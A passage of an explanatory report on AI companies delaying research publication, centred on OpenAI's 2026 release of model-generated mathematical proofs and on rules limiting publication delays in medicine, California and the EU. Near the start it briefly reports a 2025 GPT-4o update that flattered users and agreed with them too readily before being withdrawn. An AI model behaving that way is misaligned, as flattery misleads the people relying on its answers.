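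The fault only counts as a finding, though, if somebody recognises it. A user can see that a photograph is blurred, but a biologist who gets a different structure from AlphaFold 3 because a computing centre switched chips can't notice without running the prediction again elsewhere. Checking whether the structure is right is harder still and usually takes a laboratory experiment.

A model can also be popular in user trials despite a fault that expert testers notice. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that trials with a small number of users had gone well, although some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Mass use exposed the problem quickly after the launch, and the company withdrew the update within days as users complained.

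| Claim | Does ordinary use test it? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The feature rarely crashes | Yes | An honest count of failures |
| A watermark doesn't make answers worse | Only if some users get answers without it | A controlled comparison |
| A predicted protein structure is correct | Rarely | A laboratory measurement |
| The improvement comes from the new method, not from extra computing power | No | Tests that change one thing at a time |
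| The method would work in another company's model | No | An independent rebuild |

The claims that product use doesn't test are mostly the ones that make a paper worth reading. Customers can tell that a product works well enough to keep using, but other researchers need to know why it works and whether it would work elsewhere.

Peer review is also a limited test, because referees seldom rerun a system, and one of AlphaFold 3's referees could not. Customers can still use a product after the paper is published, so the fairer comparison is between testing by users alone and testing by users together with everyone who could read the paper, run the code or try to rebuild the system. Even when use does test a claim, the company holds the crash reports, ratings and complaints, so outsiders learn the outcome only if the company publishes them.

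## OpenAI's unpublished mathematical proofs in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved more than 100 open problems in mathematics. Fifteen days later the company published hundreds of proofs. Mathematicians needed only the proofs to check the results, not access to an AI lab's users or chips. The case therefore comes close to isolating the effect of the delay, which is harder to do for most AI papers because of missing code and data.

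### More than 100 results and no details

OpenAI had published results from unreleased models before. In May it shared a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented what the company called a selection of ten more results.

The September results came from a newer model, which OpenAI began training on 28 August. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, posted on 21 September, reported that this model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with more than 100 other long-standing problems across most areas of mathematics. OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes proof that month but gave no details of the rest.

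OpenAI explained the delay by saying that the pace of progress had surprised its own mathematicians and that it was discussing how to inform the field so that it could prepare and adapt. This reason was not commercial, or about safety in the usual sense. It is a fair reason to ask for advice before publishing hundreds of papers, but it doesn't explain why mathematicians couldn't at least see a list of the problems in the meantime.

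OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. With OpenAI's agreement, they instead formed an independent group and invited others to join. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, has nine unpaid members, including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. They have no power over any company's decisions. Their immediate task was to advise OpenAI on releasing the results.

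### What the advisory group recommended

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence used a form on its website to ask mathematicians what a responsible release would look like, and received over 600 replies. On 29 September it published its advice in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The group wrote that "a clear plurality of respondents" supported the recommendations, which may mean fewer than half. Because respondents chose to reply, they may also have held stronger views than mathematicians in general.

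The document opens by asking labs to stop testing advanced problems on private models at all. The rest is for labs that do it anyway. If a mathematician fully understands a result and takes responsibility for it, the group wants the usual process: a preprint, peer review and talks. For proofs that nobody yet understands, it made five recommendations about the initial release:

1. The lab should search the literature and cite whoever first introduced each idea, even if the model found the idea independently. It should also have a model rewrite each proof as a conventional, readable paper.
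2. It should promptly deposit the papers in a scholarly repository that no AI lab controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of every change. It should not use the results to market its models.
3. For each result, it should publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated computing cost.
4. It should formalise the proofs as far as possible, which means translating them into a language such as Lean. If this would cause unacceptable delay, it should state how much of each paper has been formalised.
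5. It should document how AI came to be used on each problem. For a large batch, it should also explain how it chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve.

The group also wants labs to pay for the work of understanding the proofs, with existing nonprofit institutions deciding who gets the money.

Checking results delays their release, and the group mostly favoured speed. It wanted labs to release significant results "as soon as possible", and the fourth recommendation allows publication before a computer has checked everything. Under the fifth, labs would also have to count their failures, which guards against selective reporting.

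### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on GitHub, grouped by the 372 problems they addressed. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the collection four days later in *On mass-produced math*. By their count, OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and said it had solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it produced something publishable on about 9% of them and full solutions to about 6%.

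Leech and colleagues noted that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. The two rates may refer to different sets of problems, but until October mathematicians had only the higher figure and could not see which problems it covered.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the post that accompanied the release, said only that "many" of the proofs had Lean versions. According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of a report in The Verge, OpenAI said it had formalised 300 top-line results, or 42% of the 719 manuscripts left after three withdrawals. Those results could cover at most 81% of the 372 problems, and a smaller share if several belong to the same group.

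Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement at the top of the file, but a person still has to check that this statement matches the original problem. If the problem is about all real numbers and the formal statement covers only whole numbers, a correct proof of the statement does not solve the problem. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet made this check for the collection.

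The risk is small for some results. One paper concerns the zeta function, whose zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis, still open at the time, places them all on the centre line. The model proved that none lies to the right of 7/8 and, by symmetry, none lies to the left of 1/8, which rules out a quarter of the strip. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function, so a mismatch is unlikely. Someone outside OpenAI had already repeated the check, and the result had prompted follow-up work.

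Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three on 7 October because of a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Leech and colleagues counted 14 more that needed repairs, which they considered normal for advanced mathematics. That makes 17 faulty manuscripts out of 722, or 2.4%, found within four days. The true share is probably higher, since specialists can't have read most of the collection in that time.

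Errors can spread quickly through this batch because the papers rely on each other. The 62-page proof on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions, depends on two other new results in the release. Nobody had confirmed either result by 10 October. If OpenAI had published each proof when it was ready, specialists could have started testing the underlying results before other proofs were built on them.

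OpenAI followed the group's advice only in part. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the company promised to keep every earlier version public and gave each paper its own citation details. However, OpenAI controls the repository, though it said it was still looking at alternatives hosted by the mathematical community. It promised better citations and clearer writing in future releases. It also promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes, but left the details for later.

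OpenAI did least on the third recommendation. Leech and colleagues found prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for the same ten proofs and no others. OpenAI did estimate that each result took an average of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues very loosely estimated would cost $100 to $1,000. The average is a poor guide to the hardest problems. The zeta paper did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues suspected it had taken far more than three hours.

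### Local smoothing: eight days

Later that month OpenAI held back another proof, and this time the dates are known. The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, implies that a wave that focuses intensely for an instant is much less focused at a typical moment. It also implies the Kakeya conjecture, a well-known geometry problem that mathematicians had settled in three dimensions only in 2025.

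*OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI obtained a proof for every dimension on 18 October and had a Lean version the next day. OpenAI then consulted outside experts, who advised it to publish directly, as it had done on 6 October, and it did so on 26 October.

After 19 October, OpenAI no longer needed to delay publication to check that the proof was correct. It spent the remaining week working out how to present the proof, which added no evidence that the theorem was true. The experts' advice on presentation matched what the advisory group had told every lab in September. A week is a short delay in mathematics, where a journal can take a year to referee a paper.

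*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* gives OpenAI's reason for consulting. The company had come to regard such manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", which people must still turn into understanding, so it asked experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to study each new result.

The consultation seems to have achieved more for another result released that day, a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Hundreds of papers had relied on this assumption about the minimum time any algorithm needs to solve certain logic problems. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, two of the three people who proposed it, agreed to lead the work of checking and explaining the disproof with Ryan Williams of MIT. Having such experts ready on the day of release helps readers a lot, but OpenAI could have posted the proof first and recruited them afterwards.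 Anyone writing a paper based on the hypothesis at the time would have wanted to know immediately.

### The objection to the whole practice

Some mathematicians thought the timing of the release was a minor issue. A day after the October papers appeared, the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) rejected the claim that the papers advanced mathematics and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It said, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," and called the release of over 700 files at once a demonstration of power rather than scholarship.

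The association also accused OpenAI of ignoring the central premise of the advisory group's advice. The group did ask labs not to test advanced problems on private models, and OpenAI kept doing so, defending the practice in its October post as a way to develop better tools for scientists. But the association's charge of "total disregard" for scientific norms is too strong, because the group also wrote detailed recommendations for labs that ignored its request, and OpenAI adopted some of them.

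The advisory group and the association both want people to understand the mathematics as well as know that it is true. Both also object to private models, which the advisory group warned could create "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". Once a proof exists, the advisory group wants it published quickly and explained at the lab's expense. The association instead wants mathematicians to withdraw their cooperation, which would leave fewer people to check and explain the proofs.

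The complaint about volume is relevant to delay. OpenAI released so many papers at once partly because it had let them accumulate. If it had posted each one as the model produced it, starting in September, specialists would have had the same number of papers but more time to read the early ones.

### Duplicate work and uncertain credit

OpenAI has not given a date for each proof, so how long they waited can only be estimated. OpenAI began training the model 39 days before the release, so no proof waited longer than that. Some file names in the repository include a date, probably that of a draft.

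| Result | OpenAI had it by | Published | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 or more solutions announced in September, assuming all were in the October release | 21 September | 6 October | 15 to 39 days |
| Paper on Weil classes, a topic in geometry | 18 September, from the file name | 6 October | 18 to 39 days |
| Paper on the zeta function | 30 September, from the file name | 6 October | 6 to 39 days |
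| Local smoothing | 18 October | 26 October | 8 days |

The paper on Weil classes appears to be one of the three that OpenAI withdrew. If so, the error remained in the paper for at least 18 days before publication and about one day after. OpenAI announced the withdrawal itself, so outsiders may not have found the error, but publication allowed them to look for it.

While a proof is private, other people may keep working on the same problem. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that three mathematicians were spending half their time on each of 100 solved problems. A 15-day wait would use up

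100 × 3 × 0.5 × 15 = 2,250 days

or about six years of one person's time. Not all of that would be wasted, because a second proof may be simpler or lead somewhere new. Most of the disruption also had nothing to do with the wait. Someone who had spent ten years on the Kakeya conjecture would have been overtaken whether OpenAI published on 18 October or on the 26th.

Announcing results without naming them can also do more harm than silence in one respect, because everyone working on an open problem has to wonder whether it is among them. By October OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems and published something on 372. If one person working on each had stopped for those 15 days to wait for news, 372 would have avoided possible duplication and about 3,600 would have stopped unnecessarily.

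OpenAI could have removed that doubt by naming the problems on 21 September. But other AI labs would then have known which problems a model could solve, and one of them might have published first. OpenAI did not give this as a reason for withholding the names, but any lab that wants credit for being first would have to consider it.

A mathematician who posted a proof on 1 October would have had a good claim to priority, even if OpenAI had found the result in September. OpenAI could have replied with a dated draft, but only one from its own files. Meta's ellipsoid theorem overlapped with the work of three other groups, which shows that this kind of overlap is a real possibility on well-known problems. The advisory group's first recommendation addresses a different problem of credit, which publishing sooner would not solve. The model may have reused somebody's idea without the paper citing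 that person.

### A proof anyone can check, from a model nobody else can run

Outsiders can check the reasoning by running Lean or reading the paper, but they can't rerun the model, because OpenAI hasn't released it, or rebuild it, because they don't know how OpenAI trained it.

The lack of outside access to the model hardly matters for the mathematics, since a valid proof is valid wherever it came from. It matters a great deal for OpenAI's claims about the AI. According to Constantin, the company told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. An outsider would need the model to test that, or to find out whether the three-hour average is typical and how often the model fails on problems of a given kind. The ten published prompts are of limited use because nobody else can run them on the model.

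The release therefore provides strong evidence of what the model produced but weaker evidence of how it did so. A university deciding whether to redirect its research towards such tools needs to know both.

### No product was waiting

If anything, OpenAI had a commercial reason to publish these proofs early, since they advertised a model it hoped to release. It was not holding them back to build them into a product, and its rivals couldn't use a theorem about waves to make a cheaper chatbot. That may be why the delays lasted days or weeks, while Google's reported embargo lasts six months.

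Most AI papers are also much harder to check than a proof. If OpenAI had published a new training method after the same 15-day wait, readers might have needed months and a large computing budget to find out whether it worked. The October release shows that a short wait can cause duplicate effort and confusion over credit even when results are easy to check, but we can't tell from it how much worse a long wait would be for papers that are harder to check.

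The model itself is the closer parallel to product-first publication. OpenAI said in October that it was working to release the model responsibly, but it set no date and did not publish the training method. In the terms used for Google's papers, OpenAI delayed the theorems and withheld the method that produced them.

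## Rules that would limit delay

AI companies set their own publication dates, but medical research has had outside limits on delay since the 1990s, largely because drug companies pay for many of the studies that test their own products.

### How long a sponsor may hold a university paper

Companies that pay for university research usually want to read a paper before it goes to a journal, so that they can remove their confidential information and decide whether to patent anything. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, accepts this as a reason for delay. NIH's *Developing Sponsored Research Agreements* (1994), which covers projects that may combine public and company money, describes a delay of 30 to 60 days as "generally viewed as a reasonable period". An earlier draft suggested only 30 days, which several commenters thought was too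 short. The 60 days is a benchmark, not a legal limit, and universities can agree to more or less time in a particular case.

Five years later, NIH (1999) repeated the figure in its principles on sharing research tools. It also called some practices unacceptable: excessive delay, editorial control, a company's right to approve publications, and withholding data. Publication review at an AI lab can involve all of them. The principles bind only institutions that take NIH money, though NIH hoped companies would adopt similar policies.

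Contracts apply this guidance by setting specific time limits. A model clause from the National Academies Press requires the authors to give the sponsor a copy of the paper at least 45 days before submitting it, and allows more time if the sponsor wants a patent.

Some universities tightened their rules after sponsors tried to suppress results. *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA* describes how Boots Pharmaceutical tried to stop a University of California team from publishing evidence that its thyroid drug, Synthroid, worked no better than generic versions. After a similar case, the University of Toronto and its hospitals banned contract terms that let sponsors censor results. Most American and Canadian research universities now have written limits on publication delays, usually of less than six months.

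David Blumenthal and colleagues measured such delays in a survey published in 1997. About 20% of the 2,167 life scientists who replied, all at American universities, had delayed publishing results by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. Of those, 28%, or between 5 and 6% of all respondents, did so to slow the spread of undesired results. According to the same article, that category includes scientists who chose to delay their own disappointing findings as well as those whose sponsors made them wait. The survey took place around the time NIH issued its guidance, so it can't show whether the guidance worked.

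A 60-day limit suits patents because it gives a company time to file an application, and the patent can then protect the invention after publication. Google's reported embargo protects a method by keeping competitors from reading about it, so the protection ends when the paper comes out. NIH also had leverage over universities, which need its grants, and nobody has similar leverage over Google. The 60-day limit would be easiest to copy in a contract between an AI lab and a university, since the university can refuse to sign anything longer.

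### Drug trials can wait for the product, within a limit

American law on clinical trials allows something close to holding back results until they are in products, but it limits the delay. Companies that test products regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must submit the results of most of these trials to a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov. According to the National Library of Medicine, the standard deadline is one year after the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data on the trial's main outcome.

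A company that is seeking approval for the product can certify this before the year is up and wait. The regulation, which the government publishes online in the eCFR, then gives it 30 days from approval to submit the results. If approval is slow or never comes, the results are due two years after the certification:

deadline = min(A + 30 days, C + 2 years)

Here A is the day of approval and C is the day of certification. A company that certifies at the last moment can therefore wait almost three years from the end of the trial. It can request an extension, but it has to give a reason and an estimated date, and a public official decides whether to grant it.

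The regulation treats a product's trial results differently from information about how the company makes it. The company must submit results for every primary and secondary outcome, and tables of deaths and other harms, whether the product did well or badly. It can black out trade secrets in the trial plan. It must also disclose any agreement that restricts an outside lead researcher from discussing or publishing the results.

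Another provision makes selective delay harder. If the maker of an approved drug delays the results of one trial of a new use, it must certify a delay for every other trial of that use required in the application. It can't send the good results to the register early and hold back the bad ones, as the chatbot company in the earlier example did to make its product look better than it was.

The deadline hasn't made everyone report. FDA (2026) found that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the rule had no results on the register. On 30 March 2026, the agency wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, asking them to comply voluntarily. Clinical Leader (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million for a year's delay. The FDA's commissioner blamed companies for suppressing unfavourable results, but the analysis didn't measure motive, and public money funded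 some of the trials.

The FDA could calculate the 29.6% figure only because companies register trials separately from reporting their results, so the agency can see which results are missing. Nobody can calculate the equivalent figure for AI papers.

### A maximum embargo

A maximum embargo would mainly reduce open-ended waiting. To work, it has to start on a date that the company can't easily move. With F for the day the authors finish the paper, and S and P for the launch and publication dates as before, one possible rule is

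P ≤ min(F + 6 months, S + 2 months)

The periods are only examples. In the imaginary Gemini case, the team finished its paper on 1 May and Google launched the method on 1 October, so the paper would have to come out by 1 November. The deadline would be the same even if the launch slipped to February. If the team never quite finished its draft, a paper would still be due by 1 December because of the October launch.

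The launch clock would have required Google to publish a paper on its first TPU by mid-July 2015, more than 20 months before it did. Other chip designers would have learned much sooner that they were concentrating on a type of network that Google rarely used. But the paper would have contained less data, since some of the measurements in the published version date from July 2016.

The company would lose any advantage that lasted beyond the limit. It could also discourage researchers from writing papers at all. Neither time limit would start for a method that never ships and is never drafted as a paper, and outsiders can't tell when a company starts using an unannounced method on its servers. A company could also comply by publishing a short, vague paper, so the rule would have to set a minimum level of detail, such as enough for another lab to try to rebuild the method.

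Some methods would be too dangerous to publish on schedule. The clinical-trial procedure is a reasonable model for these. Before the deadline, the company would ask an outside body for an extension, explain why, and propose a new date. No public body reviews such requests for AI papers. A company could still adopt a limit voluntarily, and its researchers would at least know how long managers could delay a paper.

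### A separate track for safety findings

Under a separate track, a paper that reports a danger, a failed safeguard or a useful defence would get a decision within, say, 30 days from someone who does not report to the product's managers. If no decision came by then, the authors could publish. If the paper described a flaw that attackers could exploit, the company could have 90 days to prepare a fix, as software makers often do.

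This would shorten the time in which customers and other labs rely on a system with a fault that its maker knows about. The company would have to pay for people who can judge the risk quickly, and those people would sometimes misjudge it and release something that helps an attacker.

Managers could still misclassify awkward safety studies as commercial, and a researcher tired of waiting could present an efficiency method as safety work. Splitting papers into findings and methods, as the drug-trial rules do, would settle many disputes over classification. Splitting won't work if the method itself is the defence, as with a new way of making a model refuse dangerous requests.

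### Confidential outside review

A company could also show the paper, code and data to independent experts before launch, under a confidentiality agreement, and let them publish a short verdict. This would address the main weakness of late peer review, because the experts could find mistakes while the company could still change the product. It would also have met the AlphaFold 3 referee's repeated requests for the code.

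The wider field would still learn very little. Other researchers couldn't build on the method or avoid duplicating it, and they would have to trust the reviewers' verdict. The best-qualified experts often work for competitors, so leaks are a serious worry. The company could also evade scrutiny by picking friendly reviewers, narrowing their questions or keeping a veto, as some evaluators' contracts have allowed. To prevent this, a journal or public funder could choose the reviewers, and the company could agree in advance to let them publish whatever they conclude.

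### A public count

A yearly count of delayed and refused papers would help most with selective reporting, because it would give readers the total they lacked in the example of 20 chatbot studies.

The count has to include papers that never came out. Suppose that researchers submit 120 papers for publication review in a year. The company publishes 90 after one month and 20 after eight months, and refuses 10. The average wait for a published paper is

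(90 × 1 + 20 × 8) / 110 ≈ 2.3 months

That quick-sounding figure leaves out the ten refusals, so a useful report would give the number of papers submitted, published, refused and still waiting, with the length of each wait.

Counting held papers takes little work, though a detailed breakdown by topic could reveal to competitors what a lab is working on. Managers could lower the numbers by warning authors off before they submit, by merging several papers into one, or by persuading authors to withdraw. DeepMind's promise to tell teams early which work they can publish would reduce submissions even if nobody intended it. An auditor could compare the count with a sample of finished projects. Outsiders currently have no total, so they would probably learn more from even an imperfect count, for the effort it takes, than from any of the other measures.

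### What conferences and journals can require

Conferences and journals can refuse a paper whose claims nobody can check. Before accepting a paper, they could require working code or enough access to the system to repeat the main experiment. They would need to define "enough" so that a website with a daily limit as tight as AlphaFold 3's would not qualify.

Such a rule would improve the papers that companies submit but would not apply to those they withhold. If it is too strict, companies may submit fewer papers and post more technical reports instead. University authors would also have to spend more time preparing their code. For years, NeurIPS has asked authors whether they provide code but has let them answer no.

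A company could technically comply with a release requirement by releasing a weaker version of its system or, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold 3, by promising to release the code later. A conference could mark a paper as provisional until its authors release what they promised.

Conferences could also require authors to disclose agreements that restrict publication, as is done for drug trials. Each paper would state when the authors finished their first full draft, whether the method was already in a product, and whether an employer could have blocked publication. This would add a few lines to each paper, and over several years it would give researchers their first good data on how long companies wait to publish.

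### Posting a fingerprint of the manuscript

A lab that wants to delay a paper can still prove when it wrote the paper by using a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the text. SHA-256, a widely used method, gives a 64-character fingerprint for a file of any length. A tiny change to the file produces a completely different fingerprint. For example, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

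The lab would proceed as follows:

1. On the day the authors finish the manuscript, they save it as a single file and attach a long random number, r. Without r, somebody who guessed the wording of a very short paper could test the guess against the fingerprint.
2. They calculate the fingerprint, H = SHA-256(manuscript + r).
3. The lab posts H in a public log that somebody else runs, so that it can't alter the date afterwards.
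4. It keeps the file and r private, without changing so much as a comma.
5. When it publishes the paper, it also releases the original file and r. Anyone can then recalculate H and compare it with the log.

If the manuscript's fingerprint matches the one in the log, the manuscript existed by the logged date. The lab could cheat by preparing two different manuscripts with the same fingerprint, but finding such a pair by trial and error takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or roughly 11 trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second.

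In the Gemini example, suppose that DeepMind posts H on 1 May and the paper on 1 November, and that a university group publishes the same method on 1 August. In November, DeepMind can prove that it had the method three months before the university group published it. But the group will still have spent those months on a problem DeepMind had already solved, because they could learn nothing about it from H. The fingerprint also doesn't show that the method works. The faulty proofs that OpenAI withdrew in October 2026 would have had valid fingerprints.

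The field would also have to decide whether a hidden draft counts towards priority. If it does, a lab can keep a result secret and still get the credit, so fingerprints might encourage longer delays. Robert Hooke tried to get credit for a secret result in 1676, when he published his law of springs as scrambled letters, which he did not explain until two years later.

A lab could also post fingerprints of two papers, one reporting that a method works and the other that it fails, and later reveal whichever turned out to be right. Numbering every log entry under the lab's name and requiring the lab to open all of them by a fixed date could prevent this. Anyone could then also see how many entries were overdue. The lab could still leave unfavourable papers out of the log, but their authors, who would also have r, could check whether their manuscripts were in it.

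### What California and the EU require

The main AI disclosure laws in force in late 2026 don't require companies to do any of this. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. By the time they release a new model, these larger companies must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A risk is "catastrophic" if, roughly, one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) does not require developers to publish training methods or research papers.

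For this narrow group of findings, California prohibits product-first publication by requiring developers to publish the summary by the time they launch. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. These reports are confidential, but the state must produce anonymised totals each year from January 2027. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

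*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy and recommends that California strengthen outside assessment. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California has since created a system of approved auditors. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that no lab has to use one, but that the governor asked state agencies in September for recommendations on compulsory verification.

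European Union rules cover methods in more detail but disclose them to fewer people. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to document them, and its code of practice offers a voluntary way to comply. AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* commits signatories to keeping that documentation up to date. The Decoder reported that the standard form covers a model's architecture, design, training methods, data sources and energy use.

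Very little of this information has to become public. Companies that build on a model receive the items marked for them in the *Model Documentation Form* without having to ask. The EU's AI Office gets the items marked for it only if it requests them and states the legal basis and purpose. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) encouraged developers to consider publishing the information but did not require it, though they do have to publish a summary of the training content. The Commission's power to enforce the rules was due to begin on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules took effect, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

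The table shows how both sets of rules would apply to papers that a company might hold back. The entries are interpretations, and the details of a case could change them.

| Unpublished paper | California's SB 53 | EU transparency rules |
|---|---|---|
| A cheaper way to train a model the company has released | No duty | Method documented for the regulator, not published |
| A training method the company has never used in a released model | No duty | No duty |
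| Evidence that a new model could help make a biological weapon | Public summary of the assessment by launch, from large developers | Mostly a matter for the code's separate safety chapter |
| Evidence that a model often gets medical facts wrong | Usually no duty | Limitations explained to companies that build on the model |
| A study of jobs lost to AI | No duty | No duty |

Even where the EU form covers a method, the company describes how it built a model but doesn't have to include the comparisons that would show whether the method caused the improvement. Those comparisons are usually the most important part of a paper.

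SB 53 contains one rule that would suit research papers well. A company that redacts a published safety document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and must keep the full version for five years. If companies did the same for papers they refused to publish, an investigator could later compare those papers with the approved ones and see whether managers had been protecting secrets or hiding bad results.
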